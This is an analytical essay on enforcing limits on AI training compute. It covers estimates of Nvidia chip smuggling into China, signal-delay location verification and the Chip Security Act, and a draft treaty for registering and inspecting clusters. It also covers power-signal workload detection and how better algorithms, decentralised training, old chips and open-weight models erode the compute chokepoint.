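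Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in the known allegations. In one, American prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has announced charges against Megaspeed, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing chips may have gone to China. If these cases are typical, an enforcer could make a large difference by checking a few big customers. But investigators may find large schemes more easily, and reporters in China found dozens of sellers with small stocks.

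Prices suggest that smuggling has not been very difficult. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Drug producers kept buying ephedrine even after controls made it more than 30 times as expensive for them.

### Whether the leak is tolerable

Whether 660,000 H100-equivalents is too many depends on what the ban forbids. Epoch AI also records the size of large AI data centres, which gives some possible thresholds:

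| Size of the forbidden cluster | H100-equivalents | How many the smuggled chips could fill | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10,000-chip cluster used as an example earlier | 10,000 | 66 | 29 to 160 |
| The largest data centre in August 2024 | 80,000 | 8 | 4 to 20 |
| The largest at the end of 2025 | 470,000 | 1.4 | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| Colossus 2 in 2026 | 1.1 million | 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.5 |

The smugglers had therefore moved far more chips than a ban on clusters of 10,000 or even 80,000 chips could tolerate. They had probably also exceeded the tolerable amount for a ban on clusters as large as the biggest of late 2025. By the end of that year they had probably not moved enough chips to fill Colossus 2, but the total was growing.

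The rate at which chips leak also matters. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, finds that AI companies have kept using older chips to train leading models for roughly four years. If leaked chips stay in use that long, a ban on clusters of 1.1 million H100-equivalents can withstand a leak of just under 275,000 a year. Epoch AI's median estimate of the leak in 2025 is 480,000. To keep the leak below 275,000 in 2026, an enforcer would have to track nearly 99% of the computing power that Nvidia sells that year.

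This calculation assumes that one violator could gather all the chips, which is right for a strict ban but harsh here. The known sellers supplied many buyers, often a few hundred chips at a time. Alibaba's big data centre at Zhangbei, China, has about 130,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's big Chinese site at Horinger at 81,000. Both are much smaller than the leading American data centres. Inspectors could look for a single large site, but chips working together from different places would be a more serious problem.

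Chinese companies can also generally rent chips in other countries without breaking American rules. The smuggling estimates leave out these chips, so they do not measure how much computing power the companies can use.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls. A researcher at the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where a chip goes after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). *Location verification* would let BIS check where chips are after companies have sold them.

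The most promising method is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Mainland China is well over 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

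Someone who wanted to hide a chip's location could delay the reply but not make it arrive sooner. A fast reply therefore proves the chip is near the server, while a slow one could mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) judged this method much harder to fool than satellite positioning. It is less precise, but an export agency usually needs to know only which country a chip is in. IAPS also found that companies could probably add the method to chips through software alone, at fairly low cost.

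In 2026, CSET researchers compared the main ways of locating chips on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and physical inspection met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and the other electronic methods failed the security criterion.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two remaining methods would be expected to detect per dollar. Physical inspection never detected more per dollar than signal timing. The researchers recommend using signal timing for most checks and following up with a small number of inspections.

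The simulation covered enough scenarios that its ranking does not depend on a few particular guesses about costs or smuggling. But signal timing may work less well in real data centres than in the simulation, since an assumption shared by every scenario could be wrong. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the method has serious limitations, and that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost and risk would deter.

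Checking chips this way is close to an ideal job for a mild enforcer. The same test applies to every chip, and the enforcer doesn't have to work out who the smugglers are. The work becomes a pursuit task when a chip replies slowly or not at all, because somebody then has to find out why. If the system checks five million chips a year and 1% fail for innocent reasons, investigators will get 50,000 false alarms a year. They would have to investigate the largest groups of missing chips first, which would give smugglers a reason to keep each group small.

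### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress since May 2025, would require checks of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of becoming law, that version would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, such as signal timing or periodic audits.

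Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a customer might know when to expect them. Rehman also objects to the long deadlines. The requirement applies to chips that companies export or transfer after it takes effect, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Since IAPS had already judged the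 software feasible, the main obstacle was probably political.

As of early December 2026, the bill is not law, but negotiators are considering it and two other chip-security measures for the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support makes some chip controls more likely to pass, but the final text could still omit or weaken this one.

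### Failures that better plans would not fix

Critics see the leaks as a sign that chips are a poor chokepoint. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of a permanent chokepoint, and that violators will get around any single point of control. For a weakly optimizing enforcer, the cause of the gaps matters. If smugglers keep outwitting competent officials, the task needs more optimization than it first appeared to. But if the officials lack staff, or their superiors do not want the rules enforced, a better planner would not help much.

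Staff shortages explain some of the gaps in enforcement. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that BIS has so few resources that it has found it almost impossible to crack down on smuggling. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), a notice of a Bloomberg article, describes staff shortages and licensing delays at the agency. An AI that read trade records could take over some of the agency's work.

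The evidence of a lack of will is more disputed. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (December 2026) reported an insider's allegation that smuggling cases had "died inside Commerce", and that investigators had turned to the FBI. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) follows one inquiry that the Commerce Department opened in 2024 and later paused, reportedly at the request of the Justice Department, which now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore's government says it asked for American help in September 2025 and received little. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and handing a serious case to prosecutors is normal. If the allegations are true, though, investigators had found suspicious shipments and could not act on them,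 so better detection would not have helped.

US export policy has mattered at least as much as smuggling. Until April 2025, Nvidia could sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with export rules, and Chinese buyers imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The US government then required a licence for the H20, but dropped the restriction in July. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 matches the H100 in peak arithmetic speed and has more memory. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of that generation.

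Supporters of the sales hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that the sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but do not appear to have slowed China's effort to build its own supply chain. If that is right, the policy gives up some of the control's benefit without making the chokepoint last longer.

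Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to mainland China. This lawful stock rivals everything that smugglers are thought to have moved in two years. The Chinese government had let in some H200s but had not approved imports on a large scale, perhaps because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. The Chinese government, which the American rules were meant to restrain, therefore controlled the chokepoint for this stockpile.

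## Finding and inspecting large computing clusters

A violator who gets chips past the controls on factories and exports still has to run thousands of them together to train one of the largest AI models, so an enforcer can look for those clusters directly. An inspector has to establish that a cluster exists, who runs it and what it is computing. Inspectors can use measurements and records to answer most questions about existence and ownership. The computation is much harder to check because the operator can disguise it.

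### Why large clusters are hard to hide

A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. With its share of the surrounding equipment, an H100 draws about a kilowatt, so a cluster of 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts day and night and has to shed about as much heat. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but cooling them takes a row of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a building this small looks odd in a satellite image.

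Smaller clusters do not stand out in this way. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use air-cooled machines like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that this is a single study using public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

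Electricity records can point inspectors to a site, but they don't show what is using the power, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, notes that satellites can see the transmission lines that feed a large site. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites would see the digging. Once inspectors are inside the building, they can tell its purpose from the racks and cooling equipment.

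Sales records help show who runs a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips with unknown owners. An owner may rent its chips to someone else, so the inspector also needs rental records.

A mild enforcer could do most of the work of finding and inspecting large clusters. It can follow a fixed procedure, comparing every satellite image and electricity bill with a list of known data centres and sending people to the places that don't match. The procedure fails against an operator who deliberately evades it, for instance by buying chips through shell companies and hiding them inside a working smelter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to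 100,000 chips. Finding those is a pursuit task that depends on informants and intelligence services.

### A draft treaty with a threshold of 16 chips

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is the most detailed design for inspecting clusters. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop anybody from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, until it is safe to do so. The draft limits training by the number of operations:

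- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approved methods, an advance report of its code and data, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the leading models in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep getting more out of the same compute.

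Under the draft treaty, owners must register any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so people with unregistered chips can do small experiments, but a forbidden run would be very slow. An owner can't avoid registration by dividing the chips among several rooms, because the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same task, or share data faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is more than a home internet connection can carry.

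Larger clusters could break the ban much faster, and the draft's timetable therefore starts with them:

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for finding all such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 4 months | Day 100 |
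| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty's articles are more ambitious than this timetable, giving countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above the threshold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of fewer than about 100 chips may be quite hard to find.

Preventing every violation would mean letting almost no chips leak, since a hundred hidden chips could break the ban in four months. Smugglers appear to have moved thousands of times as many. But with 2025 methods, a training run slightly above the limit would not endanger anybody, because it would produce a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download. The low limit means the treaty could survive some small violations as long as the methods didn't improve much.

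### Moving the chips to sites that inspectors can watch

The draft requires countries to bring all registered clusters into monitored sites. Large data centres can stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a larger building and use them over the internet, as customers of cloud companies already do. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and countries update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move chips must give two weeks' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed, which prevents owners from reporting good chips as scrap.

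A fixed procedure is enough for checking chips against the register, and inspectors don't have to check every chip. If 1% of the chips at a large site are missing, checking 299 serial numbers at random gives a 95% chance of noticing. But to have the same chance of detecting the loss of 16 chips from a site with 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 17,000, so they might as well have a machine scan them all.

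Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the treaty begins, if every new chip goes straight from the factory to a monitored site. Any chips the search misses will lose much of their value over the four years or so that they stay useful for training leading models. The pursuit task is therefore temporary if the controls on factories hold.

### How many sites to inspect

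Suppose that a share *f* of all sites is breaking the rules, and that inspectors visit *n* sites at random. Each visit has a chance of 1 − *f* of finding nothing. If there are many sites, the chance of catching at least one violator is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 10% of sites are violating, 20 visits give an 88% chance of catching one and 29 visits give 95%. If only 1% are violating, it takes 299 visits to reach 95%. If an inspector overlooks half of the violations, the effective share falls from 10% to 5%, and the number of visits needed for a 95% chance rises from 29 to 59.

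Inspectors need fewer visits when there are few sites, because they don't visit the same site twice. Suppose two of 20 sites are violating the prohibition. After 16 visits, four sites remain unvisited, and the chance that both violating sites are among them is 4/20 × 3/19, or about 3%. The inspectors therefore have about a 97% chance of catching at least one.

A single violator is the hardest case. The chance of catching it is simply the number of visits divided by the number of sites:

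| Number of sites | Chance that 20 visits catch the one violator | Visits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 19 |
| 100 | 20% | 95 |
| 1,325 | 1.5% | 1,259 |
| 30,000 | 0.07% | 28,500 |

The two largest numbers are upper estimates of how many data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts and more than 0.1 megawatts. Both estimates come from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, whom Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The draft treaty allows at most twenty *challenge inspections* per country per year. These are short-notice visits to places where somebody suspects a violation.

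Moving chips into a few sites does more for enforcement than making inspectors smarter. Choosing which sites to inspect at random also protects an enforcer that is less intelligent than its opponents. If it inspects 10 of 20 sites at random, a violator at one site has a 50% chance of being caught, however well it understands the enforcer. An enforcer that tries to guess where the violator is might do better, but a clever violator could learn how it guesses and go elsewhere.

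When there are thousands of possible sites, inspectors have to narrow them down first. A tip that reduced 1,325 candidates to 40 would raise the chance of inspecting the right one from 1.5% to 50%. The draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum partly for this reason.

Occasional visits can find hidden chips but are a poor way to catch forbidden training on registered ones. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run between visits, in little more than a day. The draft therefore requires continuous checks at every monitored site.

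### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

The treaty would let people keep running existing models, so inspectors have to tell that work from training. The available checks differ in how much the inspector has to anticipate the operator:

| Check | What it can show | Is a fixed procedure enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring power at a site that should be off | Whether the chips are idle | Yes |
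| Cameras and seals | Whether anybody has moved or rewired the chips | Mostly, if operators can't tamper with them |
| Repeating some of the declared work | Whether it gives the declared results | Yes, but it can't reveal work that the operator left out |
| Comparing electrical signals with the declared work | Whether the chips are also doing something else | Only until operators learn to imitate the signals |
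| Reading what users ask a model to do | Whether the model is doing forbidden research | No |

Under the draft, if the checks can't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors make sure they stay off. This rule suits a weak enforcer because it replaces a hard judgement about software with an easy measurement of power use. It also gives operators a reason to make their work easy to check. However, it hurts honest operators whose work happens to look suspicious.

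In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured electrical signals with a probe clamped around the cable that powers a chip. The operator's software can't alter these readings, as it could if the chip reported its own power use. The method distinguished between training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on a single Nvidia H200, but did less well against some disguised training.

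*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a different test that needs no examples of cheating. The inspector records the chip's current while the chip does only the declared work, then raises an alarm when the current looks different. Kimpson hid 188 periods of training, some as short as five seconds, among permitted work. The test detected all of them, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

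At a large site, even that rate would be too high. If 10,000 chips each set off a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. They could instead choose to respond only when many chips raise an alarm at once, as they would during a large training run. That rule would still be a fixed procedure, but it would miss training on a handful of chips.

The recording of permitted work is a more serious weakness. Kimpson found that if an operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the test can learn to accept training as normal. In one case, about 90 seconds of training in a half-hour recording made the test miss one kind of disguised training completely. The test still detected undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple check. As Kimpson notes, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes making the recording on the inspectors' own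 chips, but the recording then has to match the operator's chips closely enough to be useful.

Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a small model, and no operator tried to adapt to the detector. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a meter for a whole data centre, but its power readings come from a mathematical model. These results are good evidence that an enforcer can recognize training when the operator isn't trying very hard to hide it, but little evidence about a government that studies the detector for months before it cheats. Against such an opponent, somebody has to keep inventing new disguises and improving the test, which a fixed procedure can't do.

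### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors would have less need to interpret signals if the chips couldn't do the forbidden work. Sastry and colleagues describe one way to do this, by putting physical limits on how chips communicate with each other. The limits would cap the compute available for one training run but would hardly affect anyone who needed only a few chips.

The idea works because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging their changes to its weights. If a model has 100 billion weights and each change takes up two bytes, one exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes 64 seconds to send over a link that carries 25 gigabits per second. If the arithmetic between exchanges takes five seconds, the chips spend most of their time waiting, and the run takes about 14 times as long as the arithmetic alone. Running a finished model needs much less communication, because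 a small group of chips can answer a question without exchanging data with the rest.

Inspectors could limit the links in two ways. The draft treaty would let them require slow cables at a monitored site. This needs no new chips, and inspectors can check it by looking at the cables and measuring the traffic, but it doesn't limit the links at sites they haven't found. A limit built into the chip would also work on smuggled chips, but it would not affect the millions of chips already in use and would have to withstand owners who try to remove it.

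The United States has tried a mild version of this idea. From October 2022, its export rules restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data. Nvidia responded by making the H800 for China, with links between chips in a server that ran at less than half the speed of the H100's. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, using three times as many operations as the draft treaty would allow. The United States dropped link speed from the rules a year after introducing it. This episode shows that a modest reduction fails, but the H800's links were still more than 100 times as fast as 25 gigabits per second, so the effect of a severe reduction can't be inferred from it.

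Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate by Onni Aarne and others that built-in chip controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. They know of no significant progress since that estimate appeared in 2024. A built-in limit would leave a weak enforcer with almost no decisions to make, but the limit's designers would have to anticipate ways around it, including training methods that need less communication.

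### What could defeat the treaty

Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. Their July 2026 version, published in conference proceedings, repeats this judgement and the warning that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. They are most concerned about better training methods. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of its previous level, so the registration threshold would have to fall just as fast. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anybody could or should monitor those. The draft therefore also bans some research. A sudden discovery would be worse than steady progress because it might give no warning, and a new kind of AI might need few chips from the start.

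The other dangers are political. A country might stay outside the treaty, join it and run a secret project, or throw out the inspectors and use its chips openly. Scher and colleagues admit that keeping the chips makes that last move, a breakout, quick. At the speeds they assume, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in under two weeks. If the world destroyed the chips and the factories, they think a breakout might take a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of AI in the meantime.

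Every challenge inspection needs the agreement of the draft treaty's council, which begins with only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which these inspections are modeled, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. The US and China could still rely on their own intelligence services, but these can only raise suspicions about a building that inspectors cannot enter.

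The treaty also depends on existing models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that these models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, but models have become far more capable since then. If a finished model can do forbidden research, inspectors have to know what it is working on as well as whether the chips are training, and they can't learn that by counting chips or measuring power.

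## How better algorithms and scattered hardware weaken the chokepoint

A limit on large computing clusters works only as long as building a dangerous AI system requires such a cluster. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips, and engineers have begun to train models on chips that are far apart. A violator can get around the limit without outwitting an inspector by using these methods, using chips that companies sold years ago, or starting from a finished model that anybody can download.

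### Better algorithms and data

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then described each model's ability as

ability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*,

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If ability stays the same while *b* rises by that much, the logarithm of compute can fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means dividing compute by about six.

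The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on *k*, which comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two of them imply yearly gains of four- and fivefold, and the third twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the third result but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When they looked only at the models with the best methods at each date, the central estimate was ninefold. MIRI's draft treaty relies on an earlier estimate of threefold.

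Progress looks slower in small experiments. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) trained small models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, combining public training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute the models needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

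Scale may explain some of the difference. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. He gives the hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A violator with a small cluster would then gain less than the sixfold improvement that the leading companies get.

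Those companies now train very capable models with less compute than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the state of the art. About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. By the end of 2025, smugglers appear to have moved enough chips into China to fill more than 20 clusters of that size.

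In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure's "most" models may not include Anthropic's largest, and guessed that one of those took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models, a violator still needs a cluster bigger than 29,000 chips, or must wait for better methods.

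Progress may have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's models have been improving at predicting text four to ten times as fast in 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025. The models' measured capabilities have not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

### How fast the threshold falls

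Suppose that a dangerous system needs 10,000 H100s today. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the number needed after *t* years is 10,000/*r*^*t*. The draft treaty requires owners to register clusters of more than 16 H100s, so a violator who needs fewer than that can stay off the register altogether:

| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Chips needed after 1 year | After 2 years | Years until fewer than 16 are enough |
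|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han's small models | 5,300 | 2,800 | 10 |
| 3-fold | Earlier research | 3,300 | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1,700 | 280 | 3.6 |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best methods only | 1,100 | 120 | 2.9 |
| 50-fold | Ho and colleagues, top of the range | 200 | 4 | 1.6 |

The calculation assumes that the gains continue at a steady rate, that they apply equally to small and large runs, and that violators learn new methods as soon as anyone does. Davidson's point about scale suggests that the second assumption is too pessimistic about enforcement. Companies also keep many methods secret, which would delay a violator who can't steal them. But Ho and colleagues left out models trained on the output of a stronger model, a shortcut a violator could take.

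The calculation also assumes that training runs stay the same length. Epoch AI finds that leading developers have lengthened their runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile for them. A violator who stretched a 100-day run to nine months would need only 3,700 chips at the start. If that number fell sixfold a year, it would drop below 16 after 3.0 years instead of 3.6. Violators might accept even longer runs, since a secret project with no legal rivals may be under less pressure to finish quickly than a company racing its competitors.

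Limits on training compute weaken at the same rate. The draft treaty forbids new models that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a hundredth of Kaplan's figure. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 could be trained within that limit after about 2.6 years. At threefold a year, it would take 4.2 years.

Groups far smaller than the leading companies can already do training runs above the treaty's limit. In August 2026, researchers on Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights. They planned to use 11 racks of 72 Nvidia chips for about three months and perform about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times the limit, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is 792 chips, though each is faster than an H100. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive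 and his wife donated the computing time, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The project publishes its code, experiments and training records, so anyone with the chips could copy much of the work.

### Training on scattered chips

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator needs. Training on scattered hardware takes about as many chips, or somewhat more, but the violator doesn't have to put them all in one conspicuous building.

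In the earlier example of ordinary training over a 25-gigabit link, the chips spent 64 seconds exchanging data after every five-second step of arithmetic. *Low-communication training* avoids most of these exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites combine their changes. If they do this once every 500 steps, they spend 2,500 seconds on arithmetic for every 64 seconds of exchange, so the run takes 3% longer than the arithmetic alone. Over a 1-gigabit home connection, the exchange takes 1,600 seconds and the run takes 64% longer. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make each step less useful.

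Training that exchanges data infrequently weakens the proposal to limit the links between chips. A cap of 25 gigabits per second would cripple ordinary training but would hardly slow a run that exchanges data every 40 minutes. To slow such a run, an enforcer would need a far lower cap, which would start to interfere with permitted work.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements. In *distributed* training, a developer spreads one run over several clusters. In *decentralised* training, members of a community contribute their own hardware. Decentralised projects have produced most of the public evidence:

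- *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who needed nobody's permission to join. It scored about as well on standard tests as models of similar size from conventional clusters, though the models had learned from different data.
- *Agora* (2026) describes a model with 8.6 billion weights. Over 40 days, 330 contributors trained it on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text), mostly with consumer graphics chips. It learned nearly as well as a model trained in one place, even though some of the machines dropped out.

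The method in *Agora* also removes a limit on how small a site can be. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site with its own copy of a 100-billion-weight model needs about 20 H100s, more than the treaty lets anyone keep unregistered. In *Agora*, each machine held only part of the model.

Even so, the *Agora* run was small. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run used 2.6 × 10²² FLOP in total. The draft treaty would have required permission for a run of that size, but 19 H100s at 40% of peak speed could have done the same work in the same 40 days. At Agora's average rate per contributor, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 500,000 contributors 100 days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that the largest decentralized models from several leading projects were trained with about a thousandth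 as much compute as the largest centralized ones.

The gap may not last. Global Advisors' *Jack Clark on Exponential Growth in Decentralized AI Training* (2026) quotes Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as estimating that the largest decentralised projects have grown 20-fold a year since 2020. At that pace, they would close a 1,000-fold gap in 2.3 years. But they started from almost nothing, and growth will be harder to sustain once it requires recruiting hundreds of thousands of people. Recruiting openly also makes it hard to break the law in secret, because investigators can join the project.

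Distributed training by a single violator is the bigger worry for an enforcer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns of *compute structuring*, in which someone splits a run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold. Criminals split bank deposits in the same way to avoid money-laundering rules. The draft treaty already counts chips that work on the same task as one cluster, but inspectors have to discover that the chips are working together. If cloud companies pooled their records, a simple program could add up what each customer rents, but it would fail once a customer set up a shell company for each contract.

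Some kinds of training are especially easy to scatter. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a company that spreads an enormous run over distant sites, and notes that in practice much of the compute would go to generating artificial training data and to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores. Many machines can try tasks separately, so they rely less on fast links than machines doing pretraining.

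### Chips already sold

Closing the factories stops new chips but doesn't affect the ones people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced. If each counts as one H100, they could fill 100 clusters of 10,000. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, then after two years about 280 chips could do the work of 10,000, and the same million could fill about 3,600 such clusters.

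The stock of chips is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the computing power needed for a dangerous cluster also falls sixfold each year, the number of such clusters that the world's chips could fill rises almost 16-fold a year. Halting chip production would reduce that to sixfold, because efficiency gains account for most of the increase.

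An enforcer can't count on old chips wearing out. Companies have typically used chips to train leading models for roughly four years, stopping largely because better chips replaced them. If factories stop making chips, the old ones will stay useful until they break. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year and a tenth of the chips broke, the surviving chips could still fill 5.4 times as many dangerous clusters as the year before. An enforcer would have to remove five sixths of the remaining chips every year to keep pace with the algorithms.

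### Models anyone can download

A violator who downloads a finished model avoids most of the cost of training. *Open-weight* models are those whose developers publish the weights, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they trail the best models that companies keep to themselves. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach it:

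| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out | Days behind on December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 64 | 93 |
| Ergo, from Amazon | 175 | 177 |

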